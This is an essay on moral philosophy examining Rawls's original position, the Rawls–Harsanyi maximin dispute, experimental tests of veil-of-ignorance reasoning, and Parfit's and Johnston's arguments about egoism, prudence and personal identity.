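Rawls asks us to imagine an original position, in which people he calls the parties must agree unanimously and permanently on principles for the main institutions of their society, such as its constitution and economy. They choose behind a veil of ignorance that hides more than Harsanyi's. None of them knows his class, talents, religion, aims in life or generation, or even whether he enjoys taking risks. They do know the general facts of economics and psychology, and that goods are moderately scarce and people make conflicting claims on them.

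Someone who doesn't know what he wants will find it hard to tell which principles would be good for him. Rawls therefore assumes that the parties all want more of what he calls primary social goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which are useful for almost any aim. He also assumes that they feel no envy, so none would accept a loss just to leave others with less.

The veil keeps out arguments that Rawls considers irrelevant to justice. A man who knew he was rich might find it rational to propose that welfare taxes are unjust, and if he knew he was poor he would probably propose the opposite. *Social Position and Distributive Justice* reports some experimental support for this. When people divided resources in an experiment, their decisions fitted Rawls's hypothesis that people expect a larger share when they start with more resources and power.

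Since nothing distinguishes the parties, they cannot bargain, and an argument that convinces one will convince them all. Rawls says we can therefore treat the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random. Anyone can enter the original position at any time by avoiding arguments that depend on knowing who he is.

### Why the parties take no interest in one another

Rawls makes the parties "mutually disinterested". Each tries to get as many primary goods as he can and has no wish to help or harm the others. This doesn't make them egoists. Rawls distinguishes, much as Butler did, between interests *of* a self and interests *in* oneself. Behind the veil, each party protects his ability to pursue whatever he turns out to care about when it lifts, which may be his children or a religious order.

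Rawls bases his theory of justice on self-interested parties mainly because he wants to assume as little as possible, and a theory that relied on strong natural affection would assume a great deal. He also thinks that questions of justice arise only where interests conflict. Saints who all shared one ideal would have no disputes for justice to settle. Benevolence also gives no guidance when the people we love want incompatible things, and if everyone votes to do whatever everyone else wants, there is nothing to decide.

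In section 25 of the book, Rawls claims that mutual disinterest combined with the veil "achieves the same purpose as benevolence". If Smith doesn't know whether he is Smith or Jones, he has to consider how each principle would affect Jones. We could get a similar result by giving the parties full knowledge and making them kind, but then we would have to specify how kind they are, and the amount of information would make the problem unmanageable.

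Rawls admits that combining self-interest with ignorance fails in one case, saving for later generations. The parties don't know which generation they belong to, but they know that they all belong to the same one. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that, so if they are purely self-interested they will save nothing for their successors. Since ignorance doesn't make them consider others here, Rawls changes their motives and assumes that each party cares about someone in the next generation, as the head of a family would.

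Rawls distinguishes the motives of the parties from those of people who live by the principles the parties choose. He drew this distinction because Schopenhauer had accused Kant's ethics of being egoism in disguise, and he expected the same complaint about his own theory. Parents may let one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice. The procedure works even if both children are greedy, but the parents use it because they want a fair division. Similarly, citizens who accept Rawls's principles have a sense of justice, which he defines as a normally effective desire to comply with those principles. They know their own positions in society and could exploit them, but choose not to.

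In later work Rawls gave the parties' interests more moral content. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, explains that primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens with two "moral powers", the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties know that they have a fundamental interest in exercising these powers. This makes the theory more coherent, but it also makes it rely less on self-interest in the ordinary sense.

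### Keeping egoism off the list

The parties choose from a list of conceptions of justice, and Rawls leaves egoism off it. He requires every principle on the list to meet five conditions. It must be general, so we can state it without proper names or descriptions rigged to pick out one individual. It must apply to everyone, everyone must be able to know that it is in force, and it must rank conflicting claims. It must also be final, with no higher standard to appeal to.

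The principle that everyone should serve *my* interests fails the first condition, because it needs a pronoun or a name to identify the dictator. So does the free rider's principle that everyone except me should follow the rules. General egoism, which lets each person pursue his own interests as he sees fit, meets the condition because it singles nobody out. Rawls excludes it because it doesn't rank conflicting claims. If Smith and Jones both want the last dose of painkiller, general egoism allows each of them to take it, so the stronger or more cunning one gets it.

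Rawls grants that egoism is logically consistent, and he doesn't present this as a refutation of it. He also declines to derive his five conditions from the meaning of "morality". He thinks egoism matters because it challenges every conception of right, and he treats general egoism as what the parties would be left with if they failed to agree. Sidgwick's egoist could accept all of this, because he wanted to know what he had reason to do and never offered his principle as a way to settle disputes.

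Rawls adds that the parties would reject egoism even if it were on the list, because they could do much better by agreeing on something else. That is plausible for people who don't know whether they are strong or weak, but someone who knows he is strong may prefer to go without an agreement.

### The case for maximin

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged. This last condition is called the difference principle. The first principle has priority, so once a society can secure the basic liberties, nobody may trade them for greater wealth.

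The difference principle is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a society has three groups of the same size, and we can measure each group's share of primary goods:

| | Top group | Middle group | Bottom group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Economy X** | 14 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| **Economy Y** | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

If more primary goods always bring proportionately more utility, someone who maximises average utility will choose X, whereas the difference principle selects Y. It also ranks Y above equal shares, because Y's inequalities leave even the bottom group better off.

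Rawls compares this choice to the maximin rule, which tells us to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. He illustrates the rule with a table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision 1** | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| **Decision 2** | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| **Decision 3** | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The third decision is best under maximin because it guarantees at least $500. If the three circumstances are equally likely, it is also best under the rule that Rawls opposes, which is to maximize the average gain. Its average gain is about $633, compared with about $433 for each of the others. The two rules lead to different choices if circumstance 3 is much more likely than the others. If it has a 90 per cent chance and the other two have 5 per cent each, the second decision is worth $1,255 on average and the third only $775,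 but the third is still best under maximin.

Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a bad rule. He thinks it makes sense when we have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum we can guarantee, and might otherwise face an outcome we could hardly accept. He argues that the original position has all three features. The veil leaves the parties with almost no basis for estimating their chances. His two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, and the parties would not risk their liberties for more. A utilitarian principle might justify a serious loss of their own liberty because others gained more from it.

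Rawls disagrees with Harsanyi mainly about whether the parties can assign probabilities. Harsanyi's observer treats every position as equally likely, but Rawls sees no objective grounds for this. He assumes that the parties would distrust a probability based only on ignorance, especially when their descendants will have to live with the result. He denies that this makes them timid, since they don't know their own attitudes to risk. He also objects to how Harsanyi calculates expected value. In an ordinary gamble, we evaluate every prize by the gambler's preferences. Harsanyi's observer evaluates each life by the preferences of the person who lives it, so the average combines many people's scales, and Rawls doubts that it represents the value of the gamble to anyone.

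Even if Rawls is right about probabilities, maximin doesn't follow. A party could refuse to estimate his chances and still care how much he gets above the minimum. Rawls also needs his claim that gains above the minimum matter little, which is more plausible if the minimum is comfortable than if it is barely tolerable.

### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin leads to absurd decisions. For example, someone who followed the rule in daily life could never cross a road to buy lunch, because crossing could kill them, while staying put would at worst leave them hungry.

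Rawls had already considered a numerical version of the problem. One option pays either 0 or $n$, and the other pays either $1/n$ or 1. Maximin selects the second option for every $n$, because $1/n$ is always greater than 0. This may be reasonable when $n$ is 2, but when $n$ is 1,000 it means choosing an option that pays 0.001 or 1 over one that pays 0 or 1,000. Similarly, the difference principle seems to forbid a policy that would give the better-off a billion dollars if it cost the worst-off a penny.

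Harsanyi also objected that Rawls's theory would make us discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone fortunate enough to be, say, fairly healthy or talented. Suppose a government could either raise the worst-off group's position from 1 to 1.1 or raise everyone else's from 5 to 8. Maximin favours the first policy even if the worst-off group has a hundred members and the other group has a million.

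Rawls replies that the difference principle applies to a society's main institutions and was not meant for such choices or for every allocation of goods. He also thinks these institutions could not produce a choice between a billion dollars and a penny. In a competitive economy with equal liberties and open positions, higher rewards for some people pay for training and encourage better work, which also benefits the worst-off. Large gains at the top would therefore come with more than trivial changes at the bottom.

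This answers the road example, but the reply about billions and pennies depends on an economic prediction. Rawls himself criticises utilitarians for relying on predictions when they claim that slavery would never maximise happiness. He can fairly say that relying on his own prediction is less risky. If the utilitarian's prediction is wrong, some people may lose their freedom, whereas if Rawls's is wrong, a society may miss a chance to make most of its members much richer. But that could still be a serious loss, and Harsanyi is right that a principle which gives it no weight is hard to defend.

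Rawls later became more cautious about the difference principle. In his 1990 preface to the revised edition, he concedes that the case for it is "less evident" than the case for equal liberties and fair opportunity, and is unlikely ever to be as strong. He says the main aim of his theory would be achieved even if the parties chose average utility instead of the difference principle, as long as the other principles came first.

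Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about which moral ideals to model, not really about decision theory. Rawls leaves out probabilities because he wants to model autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi assumes an equal chance of being anyone, which expresses an ideal of impersonality. This reading fits Rawls's method. He writes that "we want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution", and he adjusts the description until its results match the moral judgements we are most confident about. So asking what a rational person would do behind a veil can't settle the dispute by itself, because the answer depends on which veil we choose, and we choose it partly on moral grounds.

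### The separateness of persons

Rawls has another objection to utilitarianism, which doesn't depend on probabilities. A person can sensibly put up with an hour in the dentist's chair to avoid a week of toothache. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked why it would not be equally rational to choose the dentist's pain for Jones if that were the only way to prevent Robinson's toothache. Rawls thinks the difference is obvious, because in the first case the person who suffers also benefits, while Jones gets nothing. He objects that classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, applies a principle suited to one person's choices to a whole society, as if its members were parts of one person.

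Rawls traces the mistake to the idea of an impartial, sympathetic spectator who imagines being each person in turn and adds up everyone's pleasures and pains. The spectator experiences everyone's desires as his own, so he has no reason to care whose they are. Rawls says this confuses impersonality with impartiality. In his view, a judgement is impartial if it follows principles that the people with conflicting claims would accept in a fair situation.

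A utilitarian can reply that we may compare Jones's pain with Robinson's without believing that they are one person, as a nurse does when she decides whom to treat first. Rawls's principles also require some people to have less for the sake of others. In the earlier example, the top group gets 8 in economy Y and could have had 14 in X. But everyone in Y has more than they would under equality, while X raises the average by leaving the bottom group with less than they would have under equality. Rawls's objection is strongest against arrangements like X, where some people have worse prospects for their whole lives so that others can have better ones, and weaker where somebody must lose whatever we do.

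The objection also applies less directly to Harsanyi. Rawls observes that the total principle would appeal to a perfect altruist, who shares everybody's experiences, while the average principle would appeal to a self-interested gambler, who expects to live only one of the lives. The gambler doesn't merge people, but he accepts a bad life for one person in exchange for a better chance for himself, and that person may never have agreed to the bet.

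### Why obey a choice made behind the veil?

Suppose Smith is rich and healthy, and his taxes pay for the care of Brown, who is nearly blind. Smith accepts that he would have agreed to this behind the veil. But he is not behind it, and he wants to know why he should pay.

A promise can't be the reason Smith owes the money, because the agreement is imaginary, and imaginary agreements do not bind people as real ones do. If Smith would have bet on a horse yesterday but Jones never asked him to, he owes Jones nothing when the horse loses today. Rawls knows this. He says the original position matters because we do in fact accept its conditions, or philosophical reflection could persuade us to accept them. Most of us believe that nobody should get better terms just because he was born rich, and we can use the veil to work out what follows from that belief. Smith should pay because the terms are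 fair, and the imaginary agreement is a way of finding out which terms are fair.

Rawls imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery maximises average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen the average principle in the original position even at the risk of becoming a slave. The slaves might answer that nobody ever made such a choice or ran such a risk. Rawls says they can't, because his own theory is just as hypothetical. They have to show that the parties would have rejected the slaveholder's principle. This is consistent with Rawls's theory, but the slaves also seem entitled to say that nobody may enslave them, whatever the parties would have chosen.

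The appeal to fairness works on Smith if he already thinks his good luck shouldn't count. An egoist doesn't think so. He can agree that the terms are fair and still ask why he should care about fairness when it costs him money.

Rawls's account of the sense of justice explains why most people do care. He relies on a psychological law that people tend to love and support whatever affirms their own good. Someone who grows up under institutions that visibly protect his interests tends to develop a desire to uphold them, and he may then act on this desire even when doing so no longer benefits him. Rawls thinks this is more likely under his principles than under utilitarianism, where people may have to accept worse lives because others gain more. The parties take this into account. They must not agree to anything they could not bring themselves to honour if they turned out to be unlucky, a problem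 Rawls calls the strains of commitment. The account explains how a person who began by looking after himself could come to want justice for its own sake, but it gives someone who never developed that desire no reason to comply.

Rawls says that the parties have already given their interests due weight, so a person can't appeal to self-interest again just because he dislikes the result. But Smith objects that the parties weighed the interests of someone who might have been Brown, and he knows he isn't Brown.

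The economist Francis Edgeworth offered a better argument from self-interest. A government makes many decisions, and a person who loses from one may gain from the next. If each decision does the most good overall, everybody is likely to gain in the long run. Rawls replies that this holds only when decisions are small and their gains and losses fall more or less at random. If a country abolishes its tariffs on imported food, landowners may be permanently poorer and industrial workers permanently better off, and later decisions may never make up the difference. Smith's position is also permanent enough for him to predict that he will go on paying. He may pay anyway to avoid prison, but he would have the same reason to pay an unjust tax.

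So the best reason to obey the choice is that it is fair, which motivates only people who care about fairness. This does not undermine Rawls's project, because he was trying to work out what justice requires, not to persuade egoists to be just.

### What people choose in experiments

In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested two of Rawls's predictions, that people behind a veil would agree unanimously and that they would choose the difference principle. The experimenters put groups in conditions resembling the original position and asked them to agree on a principle for distributing income. The groups agreed, but they overwhelmingly preferred to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

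Most later experiments have found little support for the difference principle. Only 9 per cent of participants followed it in a 2005 study by Traub and colleagues, and 13.7 per cent in a 2010 experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch. When 468 participants ranked four principles in an exercise like the original one, the floor principle had an average rank of 1.59, where 1 was the best. In 1995 Rawls himself accepted that a liberal could reasonably replace the difference principle with something like the floor principle, improving general well-being while guaranteeing everyone a sufficient minimum.

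In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied the veil to particular dilemmas in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Some participants first considered what they would want if they did not know which of the people affected they would be, then answered an ordinary version of the same problem. The problems included a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical case, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. Participants who had done the veil exercise made more utilitarian choices. Huang and colleagues report that neither probabilistic reasoning nor taking other people's perspectives explains the effect.

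In a follow-up, *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked whether a hospital short of ventilators should favour younger patients, an urgent question during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some participants first considered which policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were young or old. This shifted opinion towards saving the young in a study of 414 people and again in a replication with 1,276. Older participants who had done the exercise supported the policy, unlike those who hadn't.

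The veil has also led people to favour the worst-off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants, who chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group in a harvesting game. Participants who did not know whether they were well or badly placed in the group were more likely than those who did to tell the assistant to help the worst-off. They were also more likely to stand by their choice in a later round, when they knew how it would affect them and had a selfish reason to change it. The researchers told PsyPost that they would like to see whether the results hold for other uses of AI and in other regions and cultures.

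These findings conflict less than they seem to. In a dilemma about saving one person or five, someone who treats all six positions as equally likely has a five-in-six chance of being among the five. In the harvesting game, helping the worst-off reduces the others' harvest, but nobody dies. A veil requires people to ignore who they are, but their choice still depends on the options, the stakes and what else they know.

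These experiments don't test Rawls's argument directly. His parties are "theoretically defined individuals" who choose principles for their whole lives and don't know their own attitudes to risk, whereas a laboratory volunteer knows her own temperament and takes part for only an hour. The experiments do count against the idea that maximin is the obvious choice for anyone who doesn't know his position.

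It is harder to draw conclusions about which principles are right. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends on its results. That follows only if people judge better when they ignore who they are. The older participants' change of mind about ventilators is good evidence that their own age had influenced their first answers. Most of us would call that influence a bias, but an egoist would say those first answers were right.

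## Parfit: why favour one's own future?

An egoist sees nothing wrong with ignoring a burn because it is someone else's, but he usually thinks it foolish to ignore his own burn because it won't happen until next year. Rational egoism therefore favours one person over others but treats all times in his life alike. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls this the self-interest theory and argues that the combination is unstable. If the egoist may ask why he should care about a pain that is not his, someone else may ask him why he should care about a pain that is not happening now.

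Sidgwick had already put this question to egoists in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought it especially hard for followers of Hume to dismiss, since they believed that the self is only a series of feelings. Why should one part of the series care more about another part than about a different series? Parfit finds two arguments combined in this passage. One compares other times with other people, and the other concerns whether a person is the kind of thing that could make his own future special to him. Sidgwick developed neither, probably because he thought Hume was wrong about the self.

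### Three burns

Suppose Smith can prevent only one of three burns. A burn to his own hand today would lower his welfare by 5 units. A burn to his own hand next year would lower it by 8. A burn to a stranger today would lower her welfare by 10. The table shows how much each burn counts on three theories:

| | Smith's burn today | Smith's burn next year | Stranger's burn today | Which to prevent |
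|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral theory** | 5 | 8 | 10 | The stranger's |
| **Self-interest theory** | 5 | 8 | 0 | Smith's next year |
| **Present-aim theory, impatient Smith** | 5 | 4 | 1 | Smith's today |
| **Present-aim theory, generous Smith** | 5 | 8 | 9 | The stranger's |

On the neutral theory, it doesn't matter whose burn it is or when it happens, while on the self-interest theory only the timing doesn't matter. On the present-aim theory, Smith has most reason to do whatever best fulfils the desires he has now, so the answer depends on what he cares about. The impatient Smith cares half as much about next year's pain as about today's, and a tenth as much about a stranger's pain as about his own. The generous Smith cares almost as much about the stranger as about himself.

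The present-aim theory differs from the view that only Smith's present welfare matters, which Parfit considers absurd. He imagines being in agony that will end for ever in a minute. Pressing a button would stop it at once, but it would return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. If he should care only about his present state of mind, he should press the button. The present-aim theory doesn't imply this, because most people in agony also want, at that moment, to avoid fifty years of it.

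Parfit prefers what he calls the critical version of the present-aim theory, which also allows that some desires are irrational and others are rationally required. It could require Smith to care equally about all parts of his future. The impatient Smith would then be making a mistake, but the generous Smith would not, because caring about your whole future does not mean caring about it more than anything else.

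The self-interest theory implies that the generous Smith is irrational too. Parfit tests this with a man who chooses a painful death to save several other people. He knows the facts, is thinking clearly and wants to save them more than he wants to live. If he had refused, he would not have been haunted by remorse, and the rest of his life would have been well worth living. A self-interest theorist can call his choice irrational only by claiming that no other desire is as rational as the desire for one's own good. It is hard to believe that the wish to save lives is less rational, and Parfit thinks the same is true of a composer's wish to write a masterpiece or a scientist's wish to make a fundamental discovery. He admits that he has not proved the point.

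### "I" and "now"

A self-interest theorist can answer, without ranking desires, that a reason has force at all times. Next year Smith will have a reason to avoid the burn, so on this view he already has that reason today.

Why should a person's own pain next year give him a reason to act now if someone else's pain today does not? Rashdall had asked how anyone who knew about the whole could take the point of view of the part. An egoist replies that he is not the whole, and that he is asking what it is rational for *him* to do. Parfit points out that a present-aim theorist can extend this reply, because Smith is asking what it is rational for him to do *now*. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that "the correct perspective on one's life is from now". If reasons can be relative to a person, they seem able to be relative to a person at a time too. Parfit calls the self-interest theory "incompletely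 relative" because it allows reasons to be relative to a person but not to a time.

This makes it difficult for Smith to justify caring about his own future pain but not about Jones's pain. If he ignores Jones's burn because he doesn't feel it, he should also ignore a burn he will suffer next year, since he doesn't feel that now either. He could reply that next year's burn will be just as bad when it comes, but Jones's burn is already just as bad for Jones.

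Parfit borrows an example from Nagel to show that reasons need not last. A young man loves risk and spontaneity but predicts that in twenty years he will value security and status instead. The self-interest theory implies that he should give these future values as much weight as his present ones, though he now thinks the future ones worthless. It implies, for instance, that he should hesitate to sign a petition if it might embarrass his respectable middle-aged self. This seems wrong, since we can act only on the values we now believe to be justified.

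Past desires also raise a problem for the self-interest theory. Suppose someone has wanted for fifty years to help save Venice, and then loses interest. If the fulfilment of all her desires counts equally, whenever she has them, she may still have most reason to send money to the preservation fund, even though she will never again care whether Venice floods. A self-interest theorist will want to say that she may ignore a past desire, but this concedes that it matters when someone has a desire.

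These examples work best against egoists who think a person's good consists in getting what he wants. They are much weaker against Sidgwick's kind of egoist, who thinks it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Even if the young man despises his future values, he can hardly dismiss his future burns for that reason, because they will hurt whatever he comes to value.

An egoist could also give up neutrality about time and agree that Smith may favour the present. If he means that only present welfare matters, he has to press the button. If he means that Smith may favour the present when that is what he most cares about, he has accepted the present-aim theory and can no longer say that the generous Smith is irrational. So an egoist who makes this concession can defend selfishness as one rational option among several, but not as a requirement.

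The comparison between "I" and "now" does not show that concern for others is rationally required, so it gives opponents of egoism less than they might hope for. Without that requirement, an impatient Smith who cares about nobody else has no reason to help the stranger on the present-aim theory.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, doubts that the comparison is a problem for self-interest theorists. He thinks they need no special argument for treating one relation as important and another as unimportant. Parfit himself gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to the smell of eucalyptus, and he offers no argument for that. No doubt Parfit finds it obvious, but then the dispute rests on intuition.

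This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, since someone can consistently favour himself without favouring the present. But intuition gives egoism only limited support. Many people doubt that it is irrational to die for others, whereas hardly anyone doubts that pain matters. Parfit also warns against trusting intuitions in favour of the self-interest theory, because people have been taught it for more than two thousand years. Christian writers had no reason to question it, since they believed that wrongdoers go to hell, which would make morality and self-interest coincide.

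There is also a natural reason to treat times and people differently. If Smith gives up something today to avoid a worse burn next year, he is the one who benefits, but if he gives it up for the stranger, he gets nothing back. Rawls used the same separateness of persons to argue against utilitarianism. It justifies the difference only if being the same person matters enough, which Parfit questions in his other argument.

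### What happens when a person divides

Most people believe that whether they will exist next year is a deep fact with a definite answer. Reductionists, who recognise no further fact beyond physical and psychological connections, deny this. Parfit argues for reductionism with a case that he credits to the philosopher David Wiggins. It starts from less controversial cases:

1. Smith's body is fatally injured, but surgeons move his brain into the healthy body of his identical twin. The person who wakes up has Smith's memories and character. Smith has survived with a new body.
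2. People have survived strokes that put one hemisphere of the brain out of action. So Smith could survive with half his brain.
3. Smith would therefore survive if surgeons transplanted half his brain and destroyed the other half.
4. Now suppose that Smith is one of triplets, and that the surgeons put one half of his brain into each of his brothers' bodies. Two people wake up, and each remembers Smith's life and believes that he is Smith.

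Smith can't be just one of the two resulting people, because neither is a better candidate. He can hardly be both, because they may live on different continents, and if they later met at tennis without recognising each other, it would be odd to say that one man was playing against himself. The remaining answer is that he is neither. But Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?", since Smith would have survived if either half had been transplanted alone.

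Someone who believes in souls can insist that Smith's soul went to one of the brothers, or to neither. But each brother would be equally convinced that he was Smith, so nobody could ever find out. Parfit thinks we already know everything there is to know. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, we can know exactly what happened without deciding whether the old party ceased to exist or continued as one of the new ones. Likewise, he thinks "neither" is the best description of Smith's case, but we learn nothing more about what happened by choosing it.

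The operation is probably impossible, because surgeons could not divide the lower brain without damaging it. Parfit doesn't think this matters. He believes that surgeons have already divided one stream of consciousness into two by disconnecting patients' hemispheres, and this was the step that might have seemed impossible in principle.

If Smith is neither of the two men, he no longer exists. Even so, it would be strange for him to dread the operation as much as death. His relation to each man contains everything it would have contained if the other half of his brain had been destroyed, and in that case he would have survived. Parfit compares someone who dreads division to someone who hears of a drug that would double his remaining years and regards taking it as death. The only difference is that after division the extra years run side by side.

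He concludes that identity is not what matters in survival. Let $R$ stand for psychological continuity and connectedness with the right kind of cause, and let $U$ stand for the fact that $R$ holds between Smith and only one future person. Then personal identity is

$$PI = R + U.$$

Division removes $U$ and leaves $R$ as it was. Smith's relation to the first man is the same whether or not a second man wakes up in another room, so the value of survival must lie mostly in $R$. Smith might still prefer not to divide, because both men would love the same woman and want to write the book he had planned. But these reasons show only that division is inconvenient, not that it is as bad as death.

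### The extreme claim and the moderate claim

If reductionism is true, does Smith still have a special reason to care about next year's burn? The extreme claim is that he does not, because nothing could give him such a reason if personal identity involves no deep further fact. The moderate claim is that $R$ itself gives him one.

Parfit mentions several philosophers who thought reductionism would have the extreme consequence. Butler seems to have believed it, and Richard Swinburne held that mere continuity has no value in itself. Both took this as a reason to reject reductionism, but John Perry, a reductionist, accepted something similar. Perry thought that Smith has some reason to prevent a complete stranger's pain, and only the same reason to prevent his own future pain, unless it would interfere with his present projects.

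Parfit once answered Swinburne that without psychological continuity we could not think or act at all. He later saw that this was a bad reply, since continuity might be valuable only when it accompanies a further fact. We have special concern for our children without being identical to them, which suggests that relations other than identity can justify such concern. But an extremist can ask why, without a further fact, we should care now about what will happen to our children later. Parfit concludes that both claims are defensible and says he knows of no argument that refutes either.

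Parfit says he became less concerned about his own future when he stopped believing in a further fact, though he would still be very distressed to learn that he was going to be in great pain. He doesn't treat this remaining concern as evidence for the moderate claim. Animals that didn't care about their own futures would have been less likely to pass on their genes, so we would feel this concern whether or not it was justified.

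Even the moderate claim supports an argument against the self-interest theory. That theory requires Smith to care equally about every part of his future. But connectedness, which consists of direct links such as memories, intentions and character traits, comes in degrees. Smith has far more of these links to himself tomorrow than to himself in forty years. Parfit argues that if these links are one of Smith's reasons for caring about his future, it can't be irrational for him to care less where there are fewer of them.

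An egoist will object that every part of Smith's future is equally *his*. Parfit answers that all our relatives are, in one sense, equally our relatives, including the birds outside the window, with whom we share a remote ancestor. But this doesn't entitle our cousins to as large an inheritance as our children.

The argument makes little difference to the burns in the table. Smith will be almost the same next year as he is now, so he has little excuse for discounting that burn. The argument matters more for a boy who starts smoking, knowing that it may kill him painfully in fifty years. If the boy feels little connection to the old man he will become, we may be unable to call him irrational. Parfit still concludes that great imprudence is morally wrong, because we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

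This conclusion would be awkward for an egoist, who would need a morality of concern for others to explain why it is wrong to ruin his own old age. But it doesn't give Smith a reason to help Jones. Smith is strongly connected to himself next year and hardly at all to Jones, so he could accept the moderate claim and still care only about people who continue his own mental life. He would then want neither of the men in the division case to suffer, but he wouldn't help Jones when Jones burned his hand.

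The extreme claim implies that Smith has no more reason to prevent his own burn next year than to prevent Jones's burn. But this could be because he has a reason to prevent both or because he has no reason to prevent either. To show that he has a reason to prevent both, we need something like Nagel's claim that pain is bad whoever feels it. Reductionism removes one explanation of why Smith's future pain should matter more to him than Jones's, but it doesn't by itself give him a reason to prevent either.

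### Self-concern without a further fact

The philosopher Mark Johnston defended ordinary self-concern in *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997). He agreed that we have no separately existing selves, but denied that our concern for ourselves, our friends and our families had ever depended on them. In his view, Parfit was wrong to infer that identity doesn't matter from the claim that it consists only in certain physical and psychological facts that don't matter in themselves. If everything consists of particles, and no movement of a particle matters in itself, the same reasoning would show that nothing matters, not even agony. It is more sensible to say that some movements of particles matter because they make up someone's agony. Similarly, continuity may matter because it makes up someone's survival.

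Johnston also thought division is too strange to teach us much about ordinary life. Smith could reasonably extend his self-concern to both of the resulting men without concluding that identity never mattered.

Parfit replied that his objection did not apply to every fact that consists in other facts. Whether Smith is in agony is not a question about how to use words, even if agony consists in events in his brain. But once we know how Smith is related to the two men, asking whether he *is* one of them is only asking which description to choose, and it is hard to see how that choice could matter rationally. This reply is persuasive about division but less so about ordinary survival, where there is only one candidate and no choice of descriptions to make.

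Even if Johnston's defence succeeded, it would not vindicate the self-interest theory, because he was defending all of our ordinary attachments, including direct concern for friends and family. On his view, Smith may care specially about himself and also run across the kitchen to help his brother.

Johnston later discussed personites, which are like people but exist for less time. If people are only series of connected states, it seems that shorter series should exist too, including one that ends with Smith's next birthday. When Smith has a tooth drilled today to avoid toothache next year, that personite feels the drill but never gets the benefit. Acting prudently would then seem to mean sacrificing one being for another. Johnston thought it untenable that personites should have the moral status of people, and concluded that they don't exist. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*,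 argues that this does not follow, and that we could have a plausible ethical theory even if personites had the same moral status as people.

Johnston's own view in his book *Surviving Death* is much less favourable to egoists. According to *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, he holds that a person's own interests depend partly on whose interests that person identifies with. On this view, extremely good people put everyone's interests on a par with their own, and so, in a sense, they live on in those who come after them. Few people will believe this, but if it were true, Smith could not justify caring only about his own interests by saying that they are his, since they would be his partly because he cares about them.

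Rachels and Alter (2005) also defend the extreme claim, but without relying on reductionism. In *Nothing matters in survival*, they deny that I have any special reason to care about my future as opposed to yours. They reject various arguments for such a reason and conclude that simplicity favours doing without it. They think everyone should be neutral between people, so Smith still has a reason to prevent next year's burn, the same one he would have if it were going to happen to Jones.

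Simplicity is a good tie-breaker against the view that any pain gives Smith a reason and that his own gives him an additional one. It doesn't help much against a strict egoist, who also recognises only one kind of reason. Ehring, in *What Matters in Survival*, goes further than the extreme claim. He argues for "Survival Nihilism", the view that no relation, not even a deep further fact, could give us a basic reason for special concern about our own futures, though we are motivated to have such concern and may have indirect reasons for it. If he is right, Swinburne's deep self would not help the egoist even if it existed.

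### Agony and desire

Parfit returned to these questions in *On What Matters*, which appeared in two volumes in 2011 and a third in 2017. By then he had come to think that desires do not give us reasons at all. We have reasons to want things because of what those things are like. His best-known argument for this runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Smith will be in agony next year unless he does something now. Even after thinking carefully about all the facts, he has no desire to avoid it, and the agony would not interfere with anything else he wants.
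2. If all reasons depend on what a person now wants, or would want after such reflection, Smith has no reason to avoid the agony.
3. But everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony.
4. So some reasons do not depend on desires.

Even if agony is by definition something people want to stop, Smith has no desire now to prevent his future agony. He will want it to stop when it comes. A defender of desire-based reasons could appeal to the desire Smith will have next year. But if a desire Smith doesn't yet have can give him a reason, we may ask why a desire Jones already has cannot also give Smith a reason.

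Parfit had earlier imagined a man who cares about his future normally, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Sharon Street argues in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this seems absurd mainly because we imagine an ordinary person who has become confused. If we instead imagine someone whose attitudes all fit together, and who sees nothing at all bad about agony on a future Tuesday, he is very unlike us, and it is no longer obvious that he is making a mistake. Street can still say that you and I have a reason to avoid future agony, because that reason follows from what we already value.

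Street is right that we are poor judges of such creatures. But when Tuesday comes, the man will be in agony and will want it to stop as badly as anyone would. Many people will still feel that this counted against his choice on Monday. Street could answer that this intuition comes from our own settled concern for the future, and it is hard to see what evidence would show whether she is right.

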